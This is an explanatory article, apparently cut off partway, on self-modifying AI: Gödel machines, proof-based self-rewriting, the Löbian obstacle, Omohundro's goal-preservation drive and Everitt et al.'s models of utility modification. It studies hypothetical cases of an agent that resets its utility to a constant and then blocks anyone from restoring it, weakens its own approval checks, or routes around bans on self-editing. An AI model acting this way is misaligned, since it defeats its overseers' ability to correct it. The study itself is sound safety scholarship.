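# Self-modifying AI systems that can change their own utility functions and proof searchers

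## What does it mean for an AI system to modify itself?

A self-modifying AI system can change the code, weights (the learned numbers inside a neural network), goals or procedures that determine its later behaviour. Engineers now build language-model-based programs that rewrite parts of themselves. *Hyperagents* (2026), for example, describes agents that can edit both the code they use to solve tasks and the procedure that generates their later edits. The theory is older and mostly concerns idealised machines. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed its best-known design, the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved the rewrite useful.

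Most of the theoretical problems arise when a system rewrites either the function that scores outcomes or the procedure that decides which rewrites go ahead. Understanding why requires a little decision theory and logic.

### Agents, policies and utility

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes. At each step, the agent picks an action and the environment returns a percept, which is whatever the agent observes, such as a camera image or a score. The history is the list of actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that maps the history to the next action.

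*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) also gives the agent a belief and a utility function. The belief gives the probability of each possible percept after each action. The utility function assigns each history a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for histories that serve the goal better. Since the agent rarely knows for certain what an action will bring about, it multiplies the utility of each possible result by that result's probability and adds up the products. The total is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

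Most models also discount the future. They multiply the utility of the next step by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the utility of the step after that by γ², and so on, so that a course of action is worth

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

Discounting keeps such sums finite, so an agent can compare futures that never end. With γ = 0.9, for example, an agent that scores the maximum of 1 at every step forever gets a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

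Take a robot that will sort parcels for three hours and then stop. It can sort at most 100 parcels an hour, and its utility for each hour is the fraction of that maximum it achieves. Its current code manages 40. It could instead spend the first hour installing a new sorting routine, which it believes has a probability of 0.8 of reaching the full 100 and a probability of 0.2 of jamming and sorting nothing. With γ = 0.9, the two plans come out as follows:

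- Keep the old code: 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.81 × 0.4 = 1.084
- Install the new routine: 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 0.8 = 1.368

The robot installs the routine. A more impatient robot, with γ = 0.5, would get 0.7 for keeping the old code and 0.6 for installing the new code, so it would keep the old code. The robot that exists after the installation is the *successor* of the robot that decided to install the routine. A successor can be an edited version of the same program or a new machine that the old one builds.

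Definitions differ on whether ordinary learning counts as self-modification. For Everitt and colleagues it does not, because a policy in their sense already covers every possible history. A program that gets better at a game with practice is following one policy throughout, which prescribes different moves after different experience. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, makes the answer depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. If engineers outside a model adjust its weights, the model has not modified itself. If the boundary includes both the model and the training machinery, the same adjustment may count as self-modification. An ordinary language model that is only answering questions generally does not alter its weights. Koch advises stating the boundary before arguing about the label, which seems right, since much of the disagreement over whether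 current systems modify themselves is about what the system is.

### Four things a system can change

When the robot installs its routine, it changes its problem-solving code. It could also change its beliefs. If it had lowered its estimated probability that the routine works from 0.8 to 0.5, installing the routine would have been worth only 0.855, and the robot would have kept the old code. It could change its utility function, for instance by counting parcels moved instead of parcels sorted. It could also change the procedure it uses to approve changes, which is a comparison of two sums. In a Gödel machine, the approval procedure includes a proof searcher, the part of the program that looks for proofs that a rewrite is beneficial. Many present-day systems instead use an evaluator, such as a benchmark, to approve changes.

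Other papers divide the agent differently. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) separates what an agent can represent, how it searches, how information flows through it, how much computing power it has and how it chooses among modifications. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) treats the reward or utility interface as separate from the layer that decides which edits to accept.

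The utility function and the approval procedure deserve separate treatment because the agent uses them to judge every change, including changes to either of them. If the new sorting routine turns out to be bad, the robot counts fewer parcels, the utility function gives a lower value, and the approval procedure can restore the old routine. Later percepts can correct a mistaken belief in much the same way.

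Now suppose the rewrite replaces the utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. Three hours of anything are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 under the new function, the highest possible total. No later observation can count as a failure, so nothing prompts the robot to undo the change. A robot that has stopped sorting is worth 0 under the old function, so whether the rewrite is the best or worst option depends on which function is used to score it.

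Koch calls this difficulty the evaluative lock. If an agent uses its old criterion to approve a replacement, the old criterion has validated the new one. If it uses some further criterion, somebody has to specify that criterion and how it relates to the old one. Designers can settle the matter by stipulating which criterion applies. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) has the agent evaluate any proposed utility function by its current one, and Schmidhuber's machine follows the same rule. This rule is a design choice and does not follow from the agent's intelligence.

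The effects of rewriting the approval procedure are less visible. A robot that starts to accept any routine labelled "faster" may sort just as many parcels the next day. The damage comes later, when bad changes pass the weakened test, including some that weaken it further. *Agentic Safety* similarly argues that an agent that can alter which edits it accepts can maintain its short-term performance while later correction becomes less effective.

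Koch finds no uncontroversial current example of an artificial system that revises its own evaluation criterion. Designers change reward functions and train models on human feedback, but in those cases the people, or a higher criterion they hold fixed, still determine the standard.

### Theories and proofs

One way to approve a rewrite is to test it and check its score. But a test covers only the cases included in it, and a routine that passes today may fail next month. A proof can cover every case, which is why theorists became interested in agents that require a proof before accepting a rewrite.

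A *theory*, in the logician's sense, is a fixed set of axioms together with rules of inference. Peano arithmetic, the standard small example, has axioms for zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction. The set theory ZFC is much stronger and suffices for all ordinary mathematics. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. A computer can check such a list without interpreting the statements.

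Even if every step of a proof checks out, the theory it relies on may not be trustworthy. A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic, an inconsistent theory proves every statement, so it cannot filter out bad rewrites. The robot could use it to prove that a routine that jams on every parcel is an improvement. A theory is *sound* if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger requirement than consistency. Suppose the theory's only special axiom is "the new routine never jams". This axiom contradicts nothing else in the theory, but if the routine does jam, the theory is unsound, and the robot will approve a bad rewrite even though every step of its proof is valid.

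### How a program can contain its own description

To prove anything about rewriting itself, a program needs a description of itself to reason about. This looks impossible at first, because the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. The solution is to use one piece of text twice, once as an instruction and once as material to copy:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

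A program can print its own full code without an infinite regress, and programmers call such a program a quine. A theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 shows that in any general-purpose programming language, one can also write programs that obtain their own full text and carry out any computation on it. Schmidhuber uses the same technique to give the Gödel machine's initial software a description of itself and the hardware it runs on.

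A program may have a complete copy of its own code and still have no faster way to find out what the code will do than to run it.

### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Theories can describe themselves too. Kurt Gödel showed how to assign a number to every formula and proof, so that "this is a proof of that formula" becomes a relation between numbers that arithmetic can express. The statement "no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1" expresses the theory's consistency in its own language. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove this statement about itself.

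The informal argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* sets out in more detail, turns on a specially constructed sentence G:

1. Gödel built G so that the theory proves G equivalent to "this theory contains no proof of G".
2. Suppose the theory proved G. Proofs are mechanically checkable, so the theory would also prove "there is a proof of G". By the equivalence, that yields not-G, and the theory is inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore does not prove G.
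3. The reasoning in step 2 is elementary enough to carry out inside the theory, which therefore proves "if this theory is consistent, then G".
4. If the theory also proved its own consistency, it would prove G. By step 2, a consistent theory cannot.

The theorem allows a theory's consistency to be proved using assumptions from outside the theory, though people often take it to mean that consistency is unknowable. ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and in 1936 Gerhard Gentzen gave a proof that needs only a stronger form of induction. Both proofs use something from outside Peano arithmetic, so someone who doubts that arithmetic is consistent can doubt the extra assumption instead. A theory's proof of its own consistency would not settle the question either, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that one. The theorem does not apply to some weak theories,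 such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, but they are too weak to express the facts about programs and proofs that a self-rewriting agent needs.

A theory cannot prove its own soundness either, because soundness implies consistency. Its language cannot even express soundness in a single sentence, because no formula in that language picks out exactly the true sentences. The nearest substitute is a separate claim for every sentence A: *if the theory proves A, then A*. When A is "0 = 1", the claim amounts to consistency, so a consistent theory cannot prove all of these claims. Löb's theorem, from 1955, identifies exactly which of them it can prove.

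### Changed goals and unjustified trust

Two worries about self-modifying agents come out of this, and they are easy to run together.

Self-modification can change an agent's goals. Everitt and colleagues imagine a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for legal moves and wins. The designers expect it to look for good moves, but it finds a bug in the interface that lets it reset its utility function to a constant 1. After that it has perfect utility whatever happens on the board, and its only remaining task is to stop anyone from changing the function back. This failure does not depend on formal logic, so it can also happen to an agent that approves its rewrites by trial and error or with no test at all.

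The other worry is that an agent cannot justify trusting itself, even if its utility function can never change. Suppose the parcel robot has a permanently fixed goal and may rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. It considers building a successor that will follow the same rule and use the same theory for its proofs. The robot cannot inspect the successor's proofs, because the successor has not found them yet, so it needs a general assurance that whatever the successor proves will be true. That would require the robot to prove that its own theory is sound, which it cannot do. The theory may well be sound and the successor a clear improvement, but the robot's rule would still not allow it to build the successor on those grounds.

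## How does a Gödel machine decide to rewrite itself?

A Gödel machine can rewrite itself only after finding a proof, so its design has to specify what the proof must show and which axioms it may use. Schmidhuber specified both, along with the individual instructions that the proof-writing code can run. The design first appeared in 2003, and its fifth version dates from December 2006.

### The initial software

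The machine runs only once, in cycles numbered 1 to T, and T may not be known in advance. Its entire memory at cycle t is a string of bits, s(t). Parts of the string hold the clock, the latest input, the latest output and the software, p. The first version of p contains two programs that share the processor. One is a problem solver, which interacts with the outside world and can be any existing program, even a poor one. The other is the proof searcher.

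The usual goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the rest of the machine's life:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here r(t) is the reward at cycle t, and E[… | s, Env] is the expected value given the current state of the memory, s, and of the environment, Env. The formula has no discount factor and does not need one if the machine's lifetime is finite. Designers can choose a different utility function, such as worst-case reward, if they can state it formally. Every computation uses up cycles, so the total also reflects the time spent searching for proofs.

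### Six kinds of axiom

The searcher's theory has to cover the machine's own workings as well as the world around it. Schmidhuber divides the axioms into six kinds:

- Hardware axioms specify how the memory changes from one cycle to the next. In one example, the instruction pointer, which holds the location of the next instruction, goes up by one each cycle unless it overflows or the program jumps elsewhere.
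- Reward axioms set the cost of each instruction and physical action, and attach rewards to inputs. A typical one adds 3 to the total whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
- Environment axioms restrict how the world can respond to the machine's outputs. They may assume only that the inputs follow some computable probability distribution, or they may predict every input exactly.
- Uncertainty and string-manipulation axioms supply ordinary arithmetic, calculus, probability theory and statistics, along with rules for handling strings of symbols.
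- Initial state axioms give the contents of the memory at cycle 1, including the full text of the initial software. The quine technique makes this possible.
- Utility axioms define u.

The environment axioms are the easiest to get wrong. A designer can compare the hardware axioms with the processor's specification, and the initial state axioms with the code, but the environment axioms are assumptions about a world the designer only partly knows. The machine can use its observations to work out which of the environments allowed by the axioms it is probably in. If the true environment is not among them, the machine's proofs may be valid and still lead to bad rewrites.

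### Building a proof

A simple proof searcher would list all possible proofs in order of length, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof it needs. Schmidhuber's searcher instead runs *proof techniques*, which are programs that write proofs. A short program can write a long proof, so this can save a lot of time.

The searcher gives each technique w a probability P(w), which is higher for shorter programs, and works in phases. In phase i it runs every technique whose probability is at least 1/2ⁱ, allowing each one 2ⁱ × P(w) steps. A technique with a probability of 1/1,024 first runs in phase 10, for one step. In phase 20 it gets 1,024 of the phase's roughly one million steps.

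If a technique w, with probability P(w), could find a proof in f steps by itself, the searcher will find one within a constant multiple of f/P(w) steps. Schmidhuber calls this an optimal order of complexity because the factor 1/P(w) does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. But the factor can still be large enough to make the search impractical. If the technique is 100 bits long and each bit halves its probability, 1/P(w) is about 10³⁰. The initial searcher is therefore optimal only if constant factors are ignored, which is one reason to let the machine rewrite it.

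A technique can work on the official proof only through six instructions. *Get-axiom* adds an axiom to the proof. *Apply-rule* applies an inference rule to two earlier theorems and adds the result. If the rule does not fit those theorems, the machine stops the technique. *Delete-theorem* removes a line to free memory, and later steps can no longer use that line. *Set-switchprog* stores a candidate rewrite, and *check* tests whether the proof has reached its goal. None of these instructions lets a technique write an arbitrary line, so it cannot add an invalid step, and the machine does not need a separate proof checker.

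The sixth instruction, *state2theorem*, reads a stretch of memory and adds a theorem stating that those bits had those values at a particular time. This lets the searcher use what the machine has learned from its inputs, or run a program and use the result without deriving it from the axioms. But running the instruction can change the bits it is reading. The instruction pointer, for example, changes many times while the reading code runs. *State2theorem* therefore first checks whether the bits would stay the same during the reading, and does nothing if they might not.

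### The target theorem

The candidate rewrite is a program called *switchprog*. Once it runs, it can overwrite any part of the software, including the proof searcher. Before running it, the machine has to prove a target theorem of this form:

u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁) ]

The switchbit is a single bit of memory that starts at 0. Setting it to 1 means running switchprog, and leaving it at 0 means carrying on with the current software, which will go on searching for other rewrites. The time t₁ has to lie in the future, because the machine needs time to check the proof and act on it. The *check* instruction does this in four steps:

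1. It tests whether the last line of the proof has the form of a target theorem. If not, the search continues.
2. It tests whether enough time remains to set the switchbit before t₁. If not, the search continues.
3. It sets the switchbit to 1 and waits until the clock has passed t₁, so that the condition in the theorem holds.
4. It hands control to switchprog.

No other instruction can set the switchbit or start switchprog.

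The right-hand side of the inequality is the value of everything the current software would go on to do, including any better rewrites it would find later. Suppose the parcel robot has 100 hours left and sorts 40 parcels an hour. Count each parcel as one unit of utility, and ignore installation time. The robot has found a routine that sorts 50 an hour, and if it keeps searching, it will find one in 10 hours' time that sorts 100 an hour. Its options are:

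- Install the 50-parcel routine and delete the proof searcher: 100 × 50 = 5,000
- Keep the current software and go on searching: 10 × 40 + 90 × 100 = 9,400
- Install the 50-parcel routine and keep the searcher: 10 × 50 + 90 × 100 = 9,500

A rewrite that deletes the proof searcher would let the robot sort more than the 4,000 parcels it could sort with its present routine alone. But the target theorem for that rewrite is false, because the robot would lose the better routine. The rewrite that keeps the searcher satisfies the target theorem.

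Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version of the target theorem with ≥ in place of >. A machine that uses this version accepts any change it can prove harmless, even if the change brings no benefit.

### The global optimality theorem

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem is meant to show that a Gödel machine won't get stuck with a mediocre rewrite by taking the first one it can justify. The theorem covers any formalisable utility function, provided the machine's theory is consistent. It states that if the machine runs a switchprog because it has proved the target theorem, then running that switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce another one later.

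The proof starts from the machine's choice at t₁ between running the current switchprog and continuing to search. Continuing to search includes every switchprog the searcher might produce later, possibly infinitely many, so the target theorem compares the current switchprog with all of them at once. If continuing to search were better, the theorem's inequality would be false, and the searcher could not have proved it, assuming the theory is consistent.

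That last step works if the theory is sound, at least for statements of this kind, which means the hardware and environment axioms have to be true. Consistency is not enough, because a false axiom such as "the new routine never jams" could let the robot prove the target theorem for a bad rewrite without deriving a contradiction.

The machine proves neither property itself. Schmidhuber assumes consistency when reasoning about the machine from outside, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent machine could not prove its consistency within its own theory.

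A rewrite is also "globally optimal" only in comparison with what the present searcher would find if it carried on, not with the best program that could exist. The optimality theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever prove a target theorem, so a machine could run its poor initial software for its whole life without contradicting the optimality theorem.

### What prevents later rewrites from being destructive?

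The target theorem covers only one rewrite, but that rewrite could replace the proof searcher, and the new searcher might later approve a disastrous change. Schmidhuber answers that the utility of the first rewrite already includes the effects of all the rewrites it makes possible. If the new searcher would later wreck the machine, the first rewrite has a lower expected reward, and the target theorem is false unless keeping the old software would be even worse.

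At the bottom level of a self-improving system, a program solves problems. A program one level up improves the problem solver, and a program above that improves the improver. In most designs, people write the top program and the system cannot change it. In a Gödel machine, all these programs are part of the same rewritable software, which Schmidhuber describes as a collapse of all meta-levels into one. The machine must prove the same kind of theorem before it changes any of the programs.

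Two earlier designs by Marcus Hutter, HSEARCH and AIXI(t,l), also search for proofs about programs. Schmidhuber (2005) points out in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* that Hutter's proof searchers, unlike a Gödel machine's, are fixed, so they can never remove their own constant slowdowns, which he puts at typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A Gödel machine could start with one of Hutter's programs as its problem solver and replace it after finding a proof that something else is better.

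The answer about destructive rewrites is correct, but it leaves out how much the proof has to cover. If the axioms are true and the machine has proved the target theorem, that theorem already accounts for the later consequences. The proof therefore has to cover decisions that the searcher has not made yet.

### What the machine can change

A change can be small, such as giving the proof searcher a smaller share of the processor's time or changing the order in which it tries proof techniques. The machine might rewrite only the problem solver, perhaps to run experiments that will help it gain more utility later. It might even spend 10 years of a 100-year life building faster hardware, if it can prove that doing so will increase its total expected utility.

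Limited rewrites are often easier to justify than complete ones. Schmidhuber imagines an agent with an empty fridge at 8.00 pm, half an hour before the shops close. It does not have time to find the best route to the supermarket, but it may be able to prove that leaving now is better than staying hungry. It can change its plan for the next half hour and leave tomorrow's plans as they are.

The machine can also change its axioms. In Schmidhuber's example, it replaces or supplements its original axioms with theorems it has derived from them. Later proofs can then be much shorter because the machine no longer has to derive those theorems each time, but it still can't prove anything that didn't already follow from the original axioms.

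A Gödel machine can also change its utility function, but only if it first proves that the new function is better according to the old one. Schmidhuber uses this rule to answer the objection that the machine might adopt a bogus utility function that assigns huge rewards. The parcel robot could not justify adopting the function that always returns 1, but it could potentially justify a faster way of computing its existing function.

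The original notation leaves some room for error. The utility function is part of the memory s, and the target theorem compares the utility of two possible states of s. A careless programmer could have the machine read the utility function from the state it is evaluating, so that a rewritten function would be used to judge the rewrite. In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) prevent this by always taking the utility and reward functions from the state the machine is in when it does the evaluation. They take the model of the environment from the state being evaluated, because the machine should use whatever it will have learned by the time it reaches that state.

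The rule protects the original utility function whether or not it was a good choice. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber warn that a badly chosen function will lead the machine to a "poor" program. Schmidhuber gives an extreme case in which the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible. Proof search then only takes up time, so the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

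Removing the proof searcher is a success by the machine's own standard, but the machine cannot undo it. For example, the environment axioms might imply that a lever will always give a reward. If the lever later stops giving rewards, the machine no longer has a searcher that could find something better to do.

### Doubling the speed of a subroutine

A target theorem compares two utilities, and the machine can sometimes prove which is higher without calculating either. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that makes one subroutine of the proof searcher run twice as fast.

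Suppose the machine has a billion cycles left and the subroutine would use a tenth of them, or 100 million. The faster version saves 50 million of those cycles and takes 10,000 to install, so the net saving is 49,990,000. The rewrite makes up for the installation time once the old subroutine would have used 20,000 cycles, very early in the machine's remaining life.

A proof along these lines would have to establish that:

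1. the new subroutine always gives the same output as the old one, in half the number of steps;
2. the installation takes 10,000 cycles and changes nothing else;
3. the machine will use the subroutine often enough to recover that cost; and
4. having the extra cycles leads to more reward.

The hardware and initial state axioms are enough to prove the first two points, at least when the code is simple. The third requires some facts about how the searcher works. Proving these points doesn't require knowing how much total reward the machine will earn, and Schmidhuber suggests that such a proof may be easy to find.

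The fourth point is difficult because a faster searcher makes later rewrites happen sooner, which is good only if those rewrites are improvements. To be sure that they are, the machine needs to trust proofs it has not yet found, and the Löbian obstacle concerns whether it can justify that trust. The machine could avoid this question by giving the saved cycles to the problem solver, if it could also show that doing so would not change the timing of later rewrites.

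### The limits Schmidhuber concedes

A Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement that it cannot prove to be one. Its axioms will be too weak to prove some improvements, however much computing power it has. One can even construct environments and utility functions for which the machine can never prove a target theorem. A real machine also has limited time and memory, so it will miss improvements whose proofs are too long.

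Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, connects these limits with two results from computer science. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless every computable function has that property or none does. By Blum's speed-up theorem, some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves such a problem, another is much faster on almost all inputs.

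Schmidhuber does not think Rice's theorem matters much in practice, because it concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs and a machine with a finite life will only meet a finite number of events. That seems a fair reply to the theorem, though checking even a finite number of cases can take longer than the machine's lifetime.

The machine has to prove that a rewrite has higher *expected* utility, but it does not have to be certain that the rewrite will work. The parcel robot's new routine had a 0.2 probability of jamming, and the robot could still prove that installing it was the better choice, given axioms that included that probability. Because physical hardware also sometimes fails, Schmidhuber suggests a probabilistic version of the machine whose theorems are true only with some stated probability.

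Schmidhuber adds that these limits should not worry anyone, because if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, people cannot do much either. This is less convincing, since engineers regularly adopt changes that pass tests without proof that they will help. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and colleagues built learning programs that used a *success-story algorithm*, which keeps a self-modification only while the program's rate of reward has gone up since it was made. These programs solved a complex task in an environment they could only partly observe. Schmidhuber regards the Gödel machine as much more powerful in theory, because measuring the benefits of past changes does not show that they were the best ones available. But the success-story algorithm could accept useful changes that nobody knew how to prove useful.

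### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, tried to turn the design into working software. His 2011 paper with Schmidhuber identifies three obstacles in the original specification. The utility function adds up rewards over future time steps, which is awkward to program. The target theorem refers to the switchbit without stating what switchprog will do. The specification also leaves unclear how the memory should represent the environment, the probabilities, the lifetime and the rewards.

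Their solution uses *continuations*. A continuation is a representation of what a program is about to do next, and programming languages such as Scheme let programs handle continuations as data. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber define the utility of a state and a continuation as the expected reward in that state plus the expected utility of the state and continuation that follow. The calculation ends when nothing is left to run. The new target theorem is

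u(s, wait until t, then run switchprog) > u(s, run the scheduler)

where the scheduler is the program that alternates between the problem solver and the proof searcher. Both sides now describe something the machine could actually run.

The paper proposes two ways of looking for a rewrite that satisfies this inequality. The machine can generate theorems from its axioms until it reaches one of the right form, much as in the original design. Or it can start with a candidate rewrite, such as an optimisation that compilers already use, and run itself with and without the change on a copy of its memory until it can show which is better or time t has passed. The two methods can also be combined, so the paper describes a family of Gödel machines.

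They also argue that adding a proof searcher to an existing program is always harmless. Until the first rewrite, the searcher does little except take up a fixed share of the processor's time, say 50 per cent, and a computer twice as fast makes up for that. The argument is sound until then, but after the first rewrite the program's safety depends on the axioms and the utility function.

By 2011 they had built a virtual machine, a program that simulates a computer, to run a new language in which code can inspect and change itself. They said they were still building a full Gödel machine. Their next account was the chapter "Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation" in the 2012 book *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence*. Much of the chapter is about self-reflection, including nested *meta-circular evaluators*, which are interpreters written in the language they interpret.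 The 2011 paper had already suggested these as a simpler but inefficient alternative to a special virtual machine.

Muehlhauser (2013), in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, interviewed Steunebrink about the project a year later. By then the system was called Sleight and consisted of a compiler and a virtual machine. It divided its work into very small blocks and let a program interrupt itself between any two of them, so on an ordinary desktop computer the program had about 50 million chances per second to inspect itself. A program could read and change its own code, variables and record of unfinished tasks. It could easily disable itself in the process, but it could not crash the virtual machine.

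Steunebrink considered the technical problem of self-reflection solved, but the system still lacked the part that would make it a Gödel machine. He was working on a formal description of how Sleight runs programs, which the searcher would need as axioms, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible theoretical hurdle. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would perform. They generally work on the assumption that the object of their reasoning does not change, but a Gödel machine's prover has to reason about a running program that includes the prover.

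Steunebrink also doubted that anyone could program such a machine, switch it on and wait. He expected that people would need to test and correct a growing AI system regularly, and he was working on a separate project that took this approach. No one has fully implemented the Gödel machine since. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a more recent system named after it, tests its rewrites on benchmarks instead of trying to prove that they are improvements.

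## Would an agent choose to change its own utility function?

A Gödel machine uses its old utility function to evaluate any new one because Schmidhuber designed it to. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that almost any advanced AI system would protect its utility function even if nobody designed it to. Later work turned the argument into theorems and found agents for which it fails.

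### The goal-preservation argument

A change that a system makes to itself affects everything it does afterwards. A faster algorithm helps it pursue its goal for the rest of its existence, and a changed goal can do harm for just as long. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded the agent to want to burn books, it would start working against its original goal. An agent that can foresee this while it still loves books has a reason to prevent the change.

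The argument assumes only that the system chooses actions by their expected effect on some goal, so Omohundro applies it to neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms. He also expects such systems to write their goals down explicitly, even though their programmers may have left them implicit in a complicated algorithm. A system that expects its successors to also modify themselves will need an exact statement of what they should preserve.

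Omohundro doubts that designers could prevent self-modification by forbidding it. A capable system that cannot edit its own code might build other agents to run the improved version, or run an editable program on top of the fixed one. On this view, it is safer to build a system that has no reason to make harmful changes than to try to block those changes.

He allows for three exceptions, all of which arise because a utility function has to be stored somewhere in the physical world:

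- An agent's utility might be the total time for which its stored utility function has the value zero. It would do best by overwriting the function.
- An agent that is short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use.
- An agent in conflict with others might start to value retaliation, even when retaliation is costly. If it can show the others that it has made this change, they have a reason not to attack it.

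Omohundro credits the retaliation case to Carl Shulman. It seems the most likely of the three to matter in practice, since real systems have to deal with other agents. Haggstrom (2020) describes a paper on this kind of case that he wrote with the economist James Miller and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In one of its scenarios, an AI that makes paperclips realises that people it does not care about will fear it. It therefore cuts the weight of paperclips in its utility function to a third and divides the rest between its programmers and the flourishing of humanity. Its programmers may still suspect that it is pretending, so the change helps only if the AI can prove that the change is real.

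In the retaliation and paperclip cases, the agent uses its old utility function to decide whether to change it. It gives up part of its goal because it expects to achieve more of that goal if others are afraid to attack it, or if they stop fearing it.

### Hibbard's proposition

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gave a mathematical version of the argument in *Model-based Utility Functions*. In his model, a policy π takes the history h and returns both an action and the policy that the agent will use next:

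π(h) = ⟨a, π′⟩

The value of a policy is the utility now plus the discounted value of what follows:

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha)

Here ha is the history with the action a added, and the last term is an average over the possible next observations. The same utility function u scores every future step, whichever policy is then in use. Let π\* be the policy that always picks the action and next policy with the highest value. Hibbard's proposition is that π\* always picks itself as the next policy.

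The proof assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. It then goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at some point switching to another policy, π′, were strictly better than keeping π\*.
2. An average can be higher only if at least one of the values in it is higher. So after some possible observation, π′ does better than π\*.
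3. The history at that point is the same for both policies, so π′ can do better only by making a better choice of action and next policy.
4. But π\* makes the best available choice after every history, by definition.

Hibbard concludes that the agent will not choose to change its utility function or its discount factor. He adds that an agent could still make a mistake, or fail to stop another agent from corrupting its program.

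Requiring a strict improvement makes the agent keep its policy whenever another policy has the same value. Without this requirement, the proof would show that one optimal policy never modifies itself, but it would leave open what the other optimal policies do.

### Modifying a policy and modifying a utility function

Everitt and colleagues set out to cover all the optimal policies. They define two models in which each action has two parts. One part, such as a chess move, affects the world, and the other determines what the agent will be like at the next step.

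In the *policy modification* model, the agent chooses its next policy by name, and it can keep its current policy by naming it. The names could be the texts of computer programs. Not every policy can have a name, because a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and each action now includes a choice of policy. If every policy had a name, the number of possible rules would exceed the number of policies, which is a contradiction because the rules are the policies.

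In the *utility modification* model, the agent picks its next utility function and then acts optimally for that function. Every policy is optimal for some utility function, such as the one that returns 1 when the latest action is the one the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. An agent that can choose any utility function can therefore give itself any behaviour.

Both models let the agent make any modification at any step. Real agents can do less, but the assumption is useful for a safety result because an agent that would decline every harmful change will also decline them when it has fewer changes to choose from. The models also cover accidents. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has modified its future policy, even though it never edited its code.

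Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its original utility function, u₁, applied to what the agent really goes on to do.

### Three ways to value the future

An agent comparing two modifications has to predict its own future actions and score the results. Everitt and colleagues define three value functions that do this differently. Write uₜ for the utility function the agent has at step t, and hₜ for the history up to the end of that step. The value of an action at step t is then:

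- Hedonistic: E[ uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γuₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + … | present policy ]
- Ignorant: E[ uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + … | present policy ]
- Realistic: E[ uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + … | policies actually in force ]

A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores every step with its current utility function and predicts its future actions as if its current policy will keep choosing them. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts that each future action will come from the policy it has installed by that time.

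Designers are likely to build an ignorant agent if they think of it as standing outside its environment, unaffected by its own actions. Such an agent might accurately model what a modification would do to it. It is ignorant in the sense that its value function does not use that part of the model.

Consider again the chess agent that finds a command for setting its utility to a constant 1. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that honest play earns an average of 0.6 a step under the original utility function. After the change, every move would be equally good by the new function, so the agent would play carelessly and earn only 0.1 a step by the old one. Suppose too that it can enter the command along with a good move, so that the current step still earns 0.6. The three kinds of agent value their options as follows:

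| Agent | Keep the utility function | Set the utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 | 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 |
| Ignorant | 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 | 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 |
| Realistic | 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent enters the command, and the realistic agent declines. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing honest chess after entering it, so it is indifferent and might do either.

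Measured by the original utility function, the change leaves any of these agents with 1.5 instead of 6. But the hedonistic agent expects to gain 4, and the ignorant agent expects to lose nothing. A different discount factor would not alter the realistic agent's decision, because the change lowers its utility from 0.6 to 0.1 at every later step.

### The three theorems

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each kind of agent. A hedonistic agent acts optimally if it sets its utility function to 1 at every step, whatever else it does. Utility is at most 1, so no plan can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and this plan reaches that limit.

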